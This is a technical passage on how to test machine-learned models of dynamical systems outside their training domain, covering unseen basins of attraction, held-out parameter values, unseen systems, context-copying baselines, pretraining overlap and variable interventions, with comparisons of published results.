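The tester can check for this before fitting anything. Göring and colleagues evaluate all the library functions at the recorded states, sum their pairwise products into a matrix, and look for nonzero sets of weights that the matrix maps to zero. For the circle and polynomials up to the third degree, there are three independent sets of such weights, which give x² + y² − 1 and its products with x and y. Measurement noise will make these weighted sums slightly different from zero, so with real data the tester should look for sums that are very small compared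 with the noise. For some systems, such as a frictionless spring, no trajectory passes the check because every trajectory traces an ellipse.

The proof also depends on the library containing the right terms. When Göring and colleagues left the cubic term out of the library for the ball, SINDy's vector field was at best correct near the data. They note that a library that can't fit even the training data probably lacks important terms, but that using a very large library doesn't solve this, because too many different equations then fit the data.

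The problem is worse for neural networks flexible enough to approximate any smooth vector field. Göring and colleagues prove that infinitely many such vector fields have zero error on the training basins and an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. For example, adding a smooth bump to the true force that is zero everywhere outside the right-hand basin gives a model that agrees with every possible recording from the left basin, however long or precise. Bumps of different heights give different models, and changing the loss function can't help because the recordings are identical. The theorem doesn't apply to unseen regions where trajectories eventually lead from every part to every other part, but this can't happen when the basins are separate.

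The theorem establishes that bad models with perfect fits exist. Whether training tends to find them is a question for experiments.

### Fifty trainings per method

Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the ball in two valleys: a reservoir computer, a neural ODE and a piecewise-linear recurrent network. They trained each kind 50 times on four trajectories from one basin, then tested it from a grid of 100 starting states covering both basins. All three matched the training trajectories, but none properly reproduced the motion in the unseen basin.

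Two further experiments narrow down the cause. When the training data came from both basins, the same three architectures reproduced both, with statistical errors between 0.001 and 0.003, so they were flexible enough for the task. The recurrent network's error over the whole grid stayed high as researchers added data from one basin, but fell quickly when they added data from both.

The results were similar for a three-variable system with two chaotic attractors. The neural ODE diverged for many starting states, while SINDy, with the right library, recovered both attractors from a trajectory in one basin.

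Göring and colleagues tested whether training would at least preserve a correct solution. They took 20 recurrent networks that already worked in both basins and continued training each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in the basin left out of the data rose about twentyfold, while the error in the other hardly changed.

They then examined how the loss curved around the correct solutions. With data from both basins, the loss curved upwards along about 172 directions of change in the weights, so moving the weights in those directions raised it. Data from only one basin constrained the weights much less. The number of upward-curving directions fell to about 103, and the number of flat directions rose from about 182 to 311.

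The initial weights matter too. With the small random weights usual for these networks, every untrained network had a single resting point. Larger initial weights gave more attractors but made training almost impossible.

Researchers rarely run this kind of test. In a survey of 59 papers on reconstructing dynamical systems, Göring and colleagues counted 75 benchmark entries, of which only 3 were multistable systems (those with several attractors). *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, still calls prediction beyond the training regime "essentially unresolved".

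### Reservoir computers that found the unseen valley

Norton and colleagues got a different result from the same equations with the same parameters. They trained a reservoir computer of only 75 nodes on ten trajectories that all ended in the left-hand valley. The starting positions and velocities ranged from −10 to 10. Given ten observations from each new trajectory, the reservoir computer found the resting point in the right-hand valley and predicted the correct valley for most of a 150 × 150 grid of starting conditions, with errors concentrated along the basin boundary. It could do both even when it received only the ball's position.

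The range of the training starts made a large difference. With starts within ±8 or ±6, the model still found the unseen resting point but made more errors in the outer parts of the grid, including runs that went to spurious attractors. With starts within ±4, it missed the right-hand resting point near x = 3.16 and put a spurious one near x = 1.11.

Training on one basin worked as well as training on both, on average over ten random reservoirs and sets of starts, once the training range reached about ±7. Below that, adding more trajectories from the same range did not make up for the missing variety. Models trained either way also became less accurate when the test starts lay well outside the training range. A distant start in a familiar basin (level 2a) could therefore be harder than a nearby one in an unseen basin (level 2b).

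### Where the two results differ

The reservoir experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 500 nodes | 75 nodes |
| Training data | 4 trajectories of 40 time units | 10 trajectories of 5 time units |
| Test starts | 100, over an area of 40 in the plane of position and velocity | 22,500 in the largest map, over an area of 400 |
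| Fitting the output | Plain least squares | Ridge regression, with slight noise added to the inputs |
| Start-up signal | 1 observation | 10 observations |
| Score | Statistical and topological error | Share of starts assigned to the right attractor |

The shorter start-up signal and the reservoir's settings cannot be the whole explanation. Göring and colleagues' reservoir computer worked when the training data came from both basins, and Norton and colleagues' failed when its training trajectories started from a narrow range of states, even though it had ten observations.

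The training data are a more likely cause. Friction shrinks the ball's swings by a factor of roughly e^(−t/4), so after 20 time units they are below 1% of their initial size. The ball is therefore almost at rest for about half of each 40-unit trajectory, whereas a 5-unit trajectory ends while it is still moving.

The range of the starts matters even more, because a trajectory can belong to the left basin and still pass through the right valley, like the ball released from x = 6. Integrating the equations shows that no ball that ends on the left turns round on the far right-hand slope if the starts are within ±4, but some do if the starts are within ±6. These balls travel around the unseen resting point at higher energy without entering its basin, so the model has data on several sides of that point and has to interpolate. Norton and colleagues' reservoir computer also began to find the second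 valley as the range of starts widened from ±4 to ±6.

Göring and colleagues' whole test grid covered an area of 40, less than the 64 of the ±4 square. If their training trajectories started in the same area, the failure Göring and colleagues observed would be expected from Norton and colleagues' results, and the two studies would largely agree. A learned vector field depends on all the states the training trajectories passed through, so "trained on one basin" is an incomplete description because it specifies only where they ended. A report on an unseen-basin test should therefore include a plot of every state in the training data.

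Ridge regression may also have helped. Norton and colleagues suggest that, by penalising large output weights, it favours simple solutions that happen to extend well to new regions, but they leave this for future work. They tested only reservoir computers, so their results do not contradict the failures of the neural ODE and the recurrent network.

The right valley is a mirror image of the left, because reversing the signs of the ball's position and velocity also reverses the sign of its acceleration. This symmetry could make the task easier, since a model that shared it and learned one valley would also reproduce the other. Norton and colleagues gave their reservoir random constant inputs that break any such built-in symmetry. But Göring and colleagues used the same symmetric equations, so symmetry alone can't explain why their models failed. In both multistable systems that each group studied,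 the basins are mirror images or rotations of each other, so it's unclear how well any of these methods would find an attractor of a different shape. A simple test would be to add a constant force of 0.5 to the ball, which would make one valley deeper than the other.

Tuning is another possible difference. Norton and colleagues coarsely hand-tuned the input strength, the ridge penalty and the added noise. If results from the unseen basin guided their choices, this would be a mild form of oracle selection. The large regions of success across training ranges make a lucky setting less plausible, but anyone repeating the experiment should tune on the training basin alone.

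Göring and colleagues' topological test is stricter than Norton and colleagues' score. A model that puts the right-hand resting point at 2.5 instead of 3.16 would fail the test, which allows a gap of 0.4, but it can still get a perfect score by getting every basin right. This difference in strictness doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Göring and colleagues' models failed to reproduce the second valley at all.

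Training each study's reservoir on the other's data would separate the effect of the data from that of the settings. The full comparison would cover four combinations of data and settings, each repeated with different random reservoirs.

### Long warm-ups and nearly correct libraries

The magnetic pendulum is a harder test. An iron bob swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them, but the basins are so finely interwoven that a small error can change which magnet it stops over. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, tested a 300-node reservoir computer on an easy version of this task. They trained it on a single trajectory, optimised its settings for that trajectory, and checked whether it could reproduce the same trajectory from a start-up signal.

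The model succeeded only when the start-up signal lasted about 6 time units. Shortly after that, the bob had too little energy to escape from its magnet, so the signal already covered almost all of its path there. The same happened from other starting states, and doubling the size of the reservoir did not help. A successful forecast from a long start-up signal may therefore be weak evidence that the model can predict the outcome, because the outcome may already be settled when the forecast begins.

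Norton and colleagues, including Zhang, later trained a 2,500-node reservoir on 100 trajectories of the same pendulum, all from one basin. With a start-up signal of only 2 time units, the reservoir predicted the right magnet for 67% of starts, compared with 47% for choosing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the signal. This baseline is useful in any such test because it uses the same signal as the model. The larger reservoir and the extra trajectories may both have contributed to the improvement over Zhang and Cornelius's result.

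Only 9 of 90,000 predicted runs settled at spurious attractors. But near one of the unseen magnets, the model predicted a small, endless cycle instead of a bob at rest. Norton and colleagues count these runs as correct because they stay within 0.25 of the magnet. The runs would fail under Göring and colleagues' topological error, because the signs of the Lyapunov exponents differ between a cycle and a state of rest. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs to know which magnet the bob ends up at.

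Zhang and Cornelius also tested next-generation reservoir computing, which replaces the random network with a list of functions of the current state and a few past ones. This method resembles a library-based model and needs almost no start-up signal. When the list included the exact formula for the magnets' pull, the method predicted the right magnet for up to 98.6% of starting states. It reached 85% with only one training trajectory, as expected from Göring and colleagues' theorem.

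The result depended on placing the magnets precisely in the formula. When Zhang and Cornelius misplaced them by up to 1% of the distance between magnets, accuracy fell below 50%, where random guessing gives 33%. The regression cannot correct such an error because it adjusts only the weight of each function, and the magnets' positions are inside the functions. The right terms are much easier to supply for the ball, because every constant in its equation is a weight and a library of powers of x and y has no constants inside its functions to get wrong.

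General-purpose functions did not solve the problem. Most runs with polynomials diverged. Models with 1,000 bell-shaped functions, similar in form to the magnetic force, got 53% of predictions right, mostly for starts near the magnets. The tangled basins cause part of the difficulty. When Zhang and Cornelius raised the bob, which made the basins simpler, the models with bell-shaped functions improved considerably, but those with polynomials still failed.

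All these models fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet they often predicted the wrong magnet, even from starting states they had been trained on. As with Park and colleagues' networks, accurate single steps did not guarantee an accurate rollout. The error map should therefore include the training starting states, and the tester should check those first.

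## Testing changed parameters and new systems

Changing a parameter (level 3) or the equations themselves (level 4) can create attractors that the training system did not have, so the model may have to predict a kind of motion that is not in its data.

### Choosing which parameter values to hold out

Let r be the size of an oscillation, and suppose that it changes at the rate

r′ = μr − r³

If μ is negative, both terms reduce r and every oscillation dies out. If μ is positive, a small oscillation grows until the two terms cancel at r = √μ, which is 0.5 for μ = 0.25. μ = 0 is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which the type of long-run behavior changes.

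Suppose all the training data come from values of μ between −1 and −0.2. The table shows where a small oscillation ends up in the true system and in three wrong models.

| Model | μ = −0.5 | μ = −0.02 | μ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system, μr − r³ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No cubic term, μr | 0 | 0 | Grows without limit |
| Wrong use of μ, −\|μ\|r − r³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted threshold, (μ + 0.03)r − r³ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

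If the training oscillations are all small, the model without the cubic term fits them well. At r = 0.1 and μ = −0.5, the cubic term contributes only 0.001 of a total rate of 0.051. At r = 1 and the same μ, it contributes two thirds, so a wide range of starting states can reveal the term without any data from beyond the threshold.

The model with |μ| is harder to rule out because it is identical to the true system whenever μ is negative. Any prediction past the threshold therefore depends on an assumption about how the parameter enters the equations, in this case that the effect of μ continues in a straight line.

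The model with the shifted threshold is nearly right at μ = 0.25, but at μ = −0.02 it predicts an endless oscillation when the true oscillation dies out. A test value just short of a threshold can be harder to predict correctly than one well past it.

A level 3 test can follow these steps:

1. Run the true system at many parameter values across the range of intended use. At each value, use several starting states, discard the approach and record where the system settles.
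2. Wherever the settled behavior changes between two neighbouring values, repeat the runs on a finer grid. Runs near a threshold have to be longer. A small oscillation shrinks to 1% of its size in about 9 time units at μ = −0.5, but needs about 230 at μ = −0.02.
3. Train on several values and hold out three groups: values between the training values, values beyond them but short of the threshold, and values past the threshold.
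4. Draw the starting states from the same distribution everywhere.
5. Repeat the first two steps on the trained model to find its own threshold. Report the threshold's position separately from the errors on either side of it.

A model can interpolate across a threshold if its training data covers both sides. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) describes a neural ODE trained on 51 parameter values from 4.45 to 11.99. The system's thresholds, at about 6.45 and 9.93, fall within that range, so the model had examples from both sides of each.

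Trede and colleagues count generalisation as truly out-of-domain only when the new regime differs in kind from the training data, such as one past an unseen threshold. They point out that earlier successes relied on strong assumptions. One extension of SINDy, for example, needs a library of the ways the parameter may enter the equations. A library that contains μr but not |μ|r would exclude the troublesome model above by assumption.

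Runs at fixed parameter values can also miss some sudden changes. Durstewitz and colleagues describe systems that move to a different attractor without crossing a bifurcation, because a parameter changes too fast for the state to follow its moving attractor. If a parameter will drift during use, the tester should also vary it during rollouts, at several speeds.

### Given, inferred or refitted

A claim that a model works "at new parameters" can mean that the model was given the new values, inferred them from a short recording, or was refitted on new data, and each of these claims needs a separate check.

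| What the model gets | Type of test | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The new parameter value | Zero-shot | Retrain with the values shuffled among the training trajectories. Accuracy at new values should collapse. |
| A short recording as context | Zero-shot | Change the parameter that generated the context. The forecast should change by the right amount. |
| Data for refitting | Adaptation | Train a new model from scratch on the same data. It should do worse. |

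Papers do not always distinguish these claims. *DreamSAC* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its learned simulator as extrapolating to unseen friction and gravity, but a second training phase adapts the simulator to each task. In the Common Task Framework's parameter tests, models receive a short stretch of data from the new setting, so the scores do not measure whether a model can predict from the parameter value alone.

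*Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes about ten observed frames and generates the weights of a complete forecasting model, with no refitting. Some of the competing methods refit part of their weights on the observed frames, while others receive the true parameter values of the system to make zero-shot predictions. The reported gain of 10.78% in average accuracy therefore comes from comparing models that had different information.

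A model can infer a parameter from its context only if the context contains data that depend on that parameter. Once an oscillation has died out, recordings at μ = −0.5 and μ = −0.05 are the same flat line, so no model could tell them apart.

Forecasts may depend too little on the context, even when it is informative. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained forecasters on pairs of histories that had the same random noise and differed in only one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. It compared the change in the forecast with the change in the true future. If the true futures separate by 0.2 per step and the forecasts separate by 0.1, the response is 0.5.

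The median response was 0.46 times that of a reference forecaster, and three models responded in the wrong direction to a change of slope. The reference was given the form of the law and details such as the noise level, so a pretrained model may not be able to match its response.

The networks responded weakly even when their hidden activity contained information about the parameter. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, a linear readout of that activity recovered the parameter at least 95% as well as the reference did. Yang and colleagues could produce the right change in the forecast by editing the hidden activity directly, but changing the input usually moved the activity in a different direction. A tester who only checked whether the parameter could be read from the hidden activity would have passed models that barely used it.

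### Refitting a context for each environment

Refitting a whole network to one short recording invites overfitting. Context-based methods avoid this by dividing the model into a large part that all environments share and a smaller set of numbers, the context vector, that differs between them. In CoDA, an influential early version, the network's weights in environment e are

θᵉ = θ + Wξᵉ

where every environment shares θ and W, and ξᵉ is the context vector. For a new environment, only ξᵉ has to be fitted. For the oscillation above, an ideal context would be a single number that plays the role of μ.

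Neural Context Flows, the method of Nzoyem and colleagues, passes the context to the vector field as an extra input, f(x, ξᵉ). During training it also predicts each environment's trajectories by starting from another environment's context ξʲ and extending the vector field towards ξᵉ:

f(x, ξᵉ) ≈ f(x, ξʲ) + ∇f(x, ξʲ)(ξᵉ − ξʲ)

Here ∇f gives the rate at which f changes with the context. The approximation is accurate only if f changes smoothly between environments, so training favours vector fields that change smoothly. A stronger version adds a second-order term. For a new environment, the user freezes all the shared weights, sets the context to zero and adjusts it by gradient descent until the rollout fits the new data. This takes seconds, compared with hours for the original training.

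In the pendulum experiment described earlier, the model adapted with one trajectory for each new strength of gravity had a mean squared error of 0.000036 at those strengths. Separate neural ODEs for the new strengths had an error of 0.46, about 13,000 times higher. A single neural ODE trained on all the environments together had an error of 115. This is a root-mean-square error of almost 11, while the true pendulum never moves faster than about 4, so the model's rollouts had left the range of the real motion.

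Nzoyem and colleagues also tested six systems in environments outside the training set, again with one adaptation trajectory for each. The table gives the mean squared errors in thousandths.

| System | CoDA | Neural Context Flows |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 0.022 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.003 |
| Yeast glycolysis | 0.42 ± 0.42 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |
| Sel'kov model of glycolysis | 8.28 ± 0.29 | 2.03 ± 0.12 |
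| Brusselator (chemical oscillations) | 1,947 ± 1,160 | 377 ± 15 |
| Gray–Scott (chemical patterns) | 0.75 ± 0.65 | 3.40 ± 0.51 |
| Fluid flow | 7.08 ± 0.07 | 2.79 ± 0.09 |

Neural Context Flows had a lower average error than CoDA on five of the six systems. On the first two, however, the gap is smaller than the spread in CoDA's errors, so the advantage is clear on three at most.

Trajectories of the Sel'kov model settle at a resting point or on one of two cycles, with thresholds separating these outcomes. The training environments included all three outcomes, so this was another test of interpolation across thresholds. CoDA's error was 0.156 in the familiar environments and 0.008 in the new ones. New environments can be easier than familiar ones, so testers should report both errors.

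For the predator–prey system, Nzoyem and colleagues varied two parameters over a grid of 625 combinations and adapted the model to each. Nine training environments were enough to keep the average percentage error below 2% almost everywhere on the grid, though it rose to about 15% in one corner. Mapping the error over parameter values shows where a model stops working, much as mapping it over starting states does.

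The context in this experiment had 1,024 entries for two varying parameters, with a penalty that pushes unneeded entries towards zero. All these results used a single adaptation trajectory, so they don't show how accuracy depends on the amount of adaptation data. A tester can measure this by repeating the adaptation with, say, a quarter of a trajectory, one trajectory and four trajectories. Nzoyem and colleagues warn that the method fails if the vector field jumps as the parameter changes.

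### Chaos from non-chaotic training data

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tests whether a model that receives the new parameter value can predict behavior past several unseen thresholds. The main example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population x between 0 and 1:

x(t + 1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t))

For r between 2 and 3, the population settles at one value. Above 3 it alternates between two values, and above 3.449 it cycles through four. Further doublings come at smaller and smaller increases in r until chaos begins near 3.57. The researchers trained a small transformer, with 8,304 weights, to predict the next population from r and the populations so far. All the training data had r between 2 and 3.

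When the researchers ran the trained model at higher values of r, its cycle doubled in length seven times, reaching 128 values, before the model became chaotic. In the true map, the intervals in r between doublings shrink each time by a factor that approaches 4.6692, the Feigenbaum constant. The last factor measured in the model was 4.6687, compared with 4.6691 for the true map at the same stage.

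This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A wide class of maps with a single smooth, parabola-like hump has the same limiting factor, so the match confirms the general shape of the learned map but not its details. The positions of the thresholds are a stricter test:

| Doubling | True map | Transformer | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2 values | 3.000 | 2.969 | 2.988 |
| To 4 values | 3.449 | 3.393 | 3.452 |
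| To 8 values | 3.544 | 3.485 | 3.557 |
| To 128 values | 3.570 | 3.510 | 3.586 |

At r = 3.5, the true population cycles through four values, but the transformer predicts a cycle of eight. The transformer also predicts the wrong behavior for r between 2.969 and 3, which is inside its training range. The plain network more accurately predicted the values of r at which the behavior changes, so the ability to extrapolate does not depend on the transformer's design.

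The training data help explain the result. Trajectories started anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99, and the researchers kept the steps before the population settled, so the data cover the whole hump r x(1 − x) for each r. Raising r from 3 to 4 makes the hump only a third taller, and applying the taller hump repeatedly produces the chaos. If the recordings had begun after the population settled, they would contain a single point of each hump, such as x = 0.5 for r = 2.

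A model trained only on r between 2 and 2.5 still produced at least six doublings. When the researchers shuffled the values of r among the training trajectories, the doublings disappeared, so the model depended on the parameter.

Long-run behavior sometimes worsened as one-step accuracy improved. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training steps, the one-step error beyond the training range fell from 0.0011 to 0.00024, while the Wasserstein distance between the long-run distributions rose from 0.030 to 0.087. Using the one-step error to decide when to stop training would therefore have selected the worse model for long rollouts.

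A second one-variable map, based on a sine curve, also produced a sequence of doublings. For the Lorenz system, the researchers varied two parameters and trained the model only on settings where trajectories come to rest. On a grid of 625 settings, the model correctly predicted whether the motion would come to rest for 593. Predicting every time that it would not come to rest would be correct for at least 375. At the standard chaotic setting, the model's largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.04, compared with 0.90 for the true system, calculated by the same method.

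The last system extends the earlier oscillation:

r′ = r(μ₁ + μ₂r² − r⁴)

With μ₁ = −0.1 and μ₂ = 1, an oscillation that starts with a radius below about 0.34 dies out, and a larger one settles at a radius of 0.942. The model was trained only at parameter values where every oscillation dies out, but it predicted both outcomes and gave the lasting oscillation a radius of 0.948. Across nine parameter settings, all 36 test trajectories reached the right kind of attractor, so the model had extrapolated to new basins of attraction as well as new parameters.

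In all four systems, each parameter multiplies a term of the equations, so extrapolating its effect linearly is the right guess. The training data also had no noise. Other systems may be harder to predict. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* cites 2026 experiments by Zhai, Grebogi and Lai in which transformers failed to predict an unseen collapse, although reservoir computers that received the parameter succeeded.

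### Controlled shifts in learned video simulators

A learned video simulator predicts images instead of state variables, so it has to infer physical properties from visual input. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced eight simulated tasks to test such models. The model receives the first frame and a sequence of actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, and predicts the remaining frames. Xue and colleagues trained a separate model of about 200 million weights for each task, then changed one aspect of the scene.

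The table gives the squared errors in thousandths, first for familiar scenes and then for changed ones. The last column includes only pixels that change during the true video.

| Task | What changes | Error over the whole image | Error where something moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number of cubes, position on the table | 2.92 → 2.95 | 11.4 → 7.5 |
| Stack cubes | Direction of the target | 5.52 → 7.00 | 10.9 → 13.4 |
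| Push a rope | Length, from 2.0–2.8 m to 3.1 m | 0.21 → 0.33 | 2.6 → 12.9 |
| Move a cloth | Size and starting layout | 10.7 → 23.8 | 63.7 → 93.7 |
| Push sand | Number or layout of grains | 0.52 → 1.53 | 6.2 → 15.5 |
| Pour water | Amount of water | 2.63 → 3.49 | 11.8 → 14.2 |
| Move a robot arm | Larger workspace | 1.43 → 6.56 | 13.5 → 53.8 |
| Reach with a two-part arm | Goals in unseen corners | 0.26 → 0.27 | 5.6 → 8.9 |

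Xue and colleagues conclude that models generalise well on simple tasks with few action variables and poorly on complex ones. The errors on moving pixels don't fully support this, because the error for pushing a rope, which needs only two action variables, rose almost fivefold, more than for any other task. The whole-image error rose by only about half, because most of the image is a still background.

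These tests also belong to different levels. A longer rope or a larger cloth changes a parameter. An extra cube adds variables to the state, which makes it a new system, while a larger workspace mainly brings new states and actions. For the sand, the main text describes more grains, but the appendix describes new random layouts, which would be a much milder test.

Some failures hardly affect pixel errors. In a few videos with changed scenes, cubes suddenly disappeared, and in others part of the water vanished. Counting the cubes or estimating the volume of water in each frame would detect these failures directly.

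The ratio of the error in changed scenes to the error in familiar ones can mislead when comparing designs, so a report should include both errors. For the robot arm, a different way of feeding in the actions cut the whole-image error from 1.43 to 0.69 in familiar scenes and from 6.56 to 4.60 in changed ones, but the ratio rose from 4.6 to 6.7.

### Forecasting unseen systems from a context

At level 4, a model may face equations that have nothing in common with those in its training data. DynaMix, the small pretrained model of Hemmer and Durstewitz, addresses this with several expert networks. Each expert is a simple recurrent network that proposes the next state. Another network, the gate, compares the current state with the context and gives each expert a weight. The model's next state is the weighted average

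z(t + 1) = Σ wⱼ(t) zⱼ(t + 1)

where zⱼ is the proposal of expert j and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The weights change at every step, so the model can combine different experts in different regions of the state space. It has about 10,000 trainable weights in total.

The 34 training systems are all chaotic or cyclic. During training, the model received the first part of each simulated series as context and had to continue the series. At regular intervals, Hemmer and Durstewitz replaced part of the model's state with values inferred from the data. At test time, the model received only the context and ran without these replacements.

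Hemmer and Durstewitz say the pretrained forecasters had weaker long-run results in the earlier comparison because those models treat variables separately, are trained for short forecasts and repeat the context. They also compared DynaMix with models trained on each test context, including neural ODEs and reservoir computers. DynaMix performed about as well as these models and sometimes better.

In one test on the Sel'kov model, the context covered part of the state space, and the rollouts began from states outside it. DynaMix still produced the correct cycle, although all its training systems had three variables and the Sel'kov model has two.

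### Copying the context as a baseline

A model that only copies its context can appear to understand a new system. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) uses this strategy as a baseline. The algorithm takes the last D values of the context, searches the earlier part for the most similar stretch of the same length, and copies the values that followed it. If the context is 3, 5, 8, 6, 3, 5 and D is 2, the last two values match the first two, so the forecast is 8, 6, 3, 5. For longer forecasts, the algorithm repeats this block.

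Zhang and Gilpin tested the copying baseline on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 contexts from each. Each context had 512 points, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and the forecast covered the next 10 Lyapunov times. Copying beat every pretrained model they tested, including Chronos, TimesFM and DynaMix, in both forecast error and the match between the true and predicted attractors. Models trained on squared error, such as TimesFM, tended to drift towards the average, as expected for long forecasts of chaotic systems.

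The baseline works because chaotic systems often return close to earlier states. On an attractor of fractal dimension d, the distance to the best match among L points shrinks roughly as L^(−1/d). The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so halving the distance requires a context about four times as long. Halving this initial error extends an accurate forecast by only about 0.7 Lyapunov times.

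The results for DynaMix seem to conflict, but the two tests used different inputs and forecast lengths. Zhang and Gilpin gave every model one variable at a time and forecast 300 steps. Hemmer and Durstewitz designed DynaMix to use all the variables together, gave it contexts of 2,000 steps and forecast 10,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the copying algorithm would repeat the same block at least 19 times, so its forecast would be periodic and have no positive Lyapunov exponent.

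A test of an unseen system should therefore include the copying baseline, given the same context as the model, and at least one task that copying can't solve. One such task is to start the rollout from a state far from everything in the context. Another is to check whether a long rollout has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

### Checking for overlap with the pretraining data

A model can also copy from its pretraining data. If a "new" system was already in those data, a good score may reflect memory instead of inference. Hemmer and Durstewitz note that Panda, one of the forecasters they compared, had trained on variants of their test systems, which biased the test in its favor. DynaMix still matched Panda on short forecasts and beat it on long-run behavior.

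The first check is to compare the two lists of systems, but different names or equations can describe the same system. For example, the forces x − x³/10 and x − x³ were both used earlier for the ball between two valleys, and measuring x and y in units √10 times larger turns the first system into the second. Many pretrained models rescale every series to a standard deviation of 1, which makes recordings from the two systems identical. The check should therefore compare the equations after rescaling the variables and time, and all parameter variants of a system should go on the same side of the split.

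If the pretraining data are available, the tester can also compare the test series with them directly, for example by running the copying algorithm on the pretraining data instead of the context. If the best match there continues almost exactly like the test series, the test can't distinguish memory from inference. Unrelated systems can produce similar short stretches, so the tester should check whether the match is closer than those found for systems known to be unrelated.

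When developers have not published their pretraining data, the safest test systems are ones that did not exist during pretraining, such as equations with randomly chosen terms. The tester should keep only systems whose trajectories stay bounded, and check that some settle to a fixed point, some cycle and some are chaotic. Reporting scores separately for each kind prevents good results on easy systems from hiding failures on harder ones.

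## Testing under interventions on variables

A variable intervention (level 5) sets the value of a variable from outside the system, overriding the equation that normally determines it, whereas a parameter change alters an equation that still applies. Recordings of the undisturbed system may not determine how the other variables respond to the intervention, so a level 5 test needs its own data and its own way of running the model.

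### Writing the intervention as equations

To hold one variable x_i of the system dx/dt = f(x) at the value c from time s onwards, the tester makes three changes:

x_i(s) = c

dx_i/dt = 0

dx_j/dt = f_j(x, with c in place of x_i), for every other variable j

Peters and colleagues write only the first two, replacing the starting value and the equation. The third follows because x_i stays at c.

With the earlier numbers for hares and lynx, holding the lynx at 9 turns the hare equation into dH/dt = 0.1H, so the hares multiply without limit. Holding them at 12 turns it into dH/dt = −0.2H, so the hares die out. The cycle disappears in both cases because it depends on both equations.

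A hold also has to make physical sense. Suppose a tester holds the ball between two valleys at x = 1 but leaves the velocity equation unchanged. The velocity then settles at 1.8, although the ball isn't moving. To hold the position of anything with momentum, the tester also has to hold its velocity at zero.

### Holds, pushes, inputs and treatment rules

A lasting hold is the easiest intervention to analyse, but many real interventions take other forms. A brief push changes the state once and leaves every equation unchanged. If hunters shoot four of nine lynx in one night, the populations then follow the same equations as before, starting from five lynx. For a model that receives the full state, testing a push is the same as testing a new starting state (level 2). A temporary hold combines a lasting hold with a push, since the variable's own equation applies again when the hold ends, starting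 from c.

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, also distinguish soft interventions, which add a term to a variable's equation while its causes continue to affect it. For example, suppose two extra lynx are released each year. The hare population still stops changing only when there are 10 lynx, and the lynx population now stays at 10 only if the number of hares falls from 25 to 15. The releases therefore leave the long-run number of lynx unchanged and reduce the long-run number of hares by ten. A model that treated the releases as holding the number of lynx at a higher value would get these long-run numbers badly wrong.

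A time-varying input sets the variable to a planned course c(t), such as a step, a ramp or a wave. Even a large input can be a weak test if it varies quickly. If the number of lynx swings between 5 and 15 with a period of 6.3 years, the hare population peaks at 2.7 times its lowest level. With a period of 0.63 years, the peak is only 11% above the lowest level, because growth and decline alternate too quickly for the population to change much.

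A treatment rule sets the input according to the state, as when an anaesthetist adjusts the dose during surgery. To test a model under such a rule, the tester can either give it the treatments from the true run (open loop) or apply the rule to the model's own predictions (closed loop). Both tests are worth reporting because their results can differ.

### Running a model under an intervention

The table shows how to impose each kind on three types of model.

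| Intervention | Neural ODE | Step-by-step model | Model with a context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting hold | Set x_i to c and return 0 as its rate of change | Reset x_i to c before every step | Supply c as a known future input, or reset x_i between short forecasts |
| Brief push | Stop the solver, change x_i, restart | Change x_i once between steps | Add observations from after the push |
| Time-varying input | Replace x_i with c(t) whenever the solver calls the network | Reset x_i to c(t) before every step | Supply c(t) as a known future input |
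| Treatment rule | Compute the treatment from the current predicted state | Compute the treatment from the last prediction | Forecast in short pieces and apply the rule between them |

A neural ODE is the simplest model to intervene on if each variable has its own entry in the state. The solver calls the network several times within each step, so the intervention belongs inside the function that the solver calls. Resetting x_i only at the measurement times lets it drift between them.

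For a step-by-step model, resetting the variable may not be enough, even if the model is perfect. Suppose that x grows at a rate equal to y, while y decays:

x′ = y

y′ = −y

From y = 1, an exact map with a step of one time unit adds 0.63 to x, because y falls during the step. In the true system, holding y at 1 for the same time adds 1 to x. Even if y is reset to 1 before every step, the map still adds only 0.63 each time. With resets before steps of 0.1, x gains about 5% too little instead of 37%. Steps therefore have to be short compared with the time the held variable would otherwise take to change. A long step also includes indirect effects that pass through the held variable, and holding that variable should block them.

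Recurrent networks and reservoir computers also have memory, since their hidden state carries earlier values of the variable for some time after the hold begins. They can also infer the variable's old behavior from the other variables. For example, a network that infers the lynx population from past hare counts will continue to infer a cycling population after someone has fixed the number of lynx.

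A context window can still contain history from before the intervention. If a context of 512 points ends ten points after the hold began, 502 of them describe the uncontrolled system. Overwriting the whole lynx history with c creates a record that the system could not have produced, in which hares rise and fall while the number of lynx stays constant. A forecaster that treats every variable as a separate series gives the same hare forecast whatever happens to the lynx. One that produces its whole forecast in a single pass has no intermediate step at which to reset the lynx to c.

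Some forecasters accept known future values of a variable, so a tester can supply the values set by an intervention. But the input doesn't show that someone set them, so the model may still use a false link, like the one from X to Y in the hidden-driver example.

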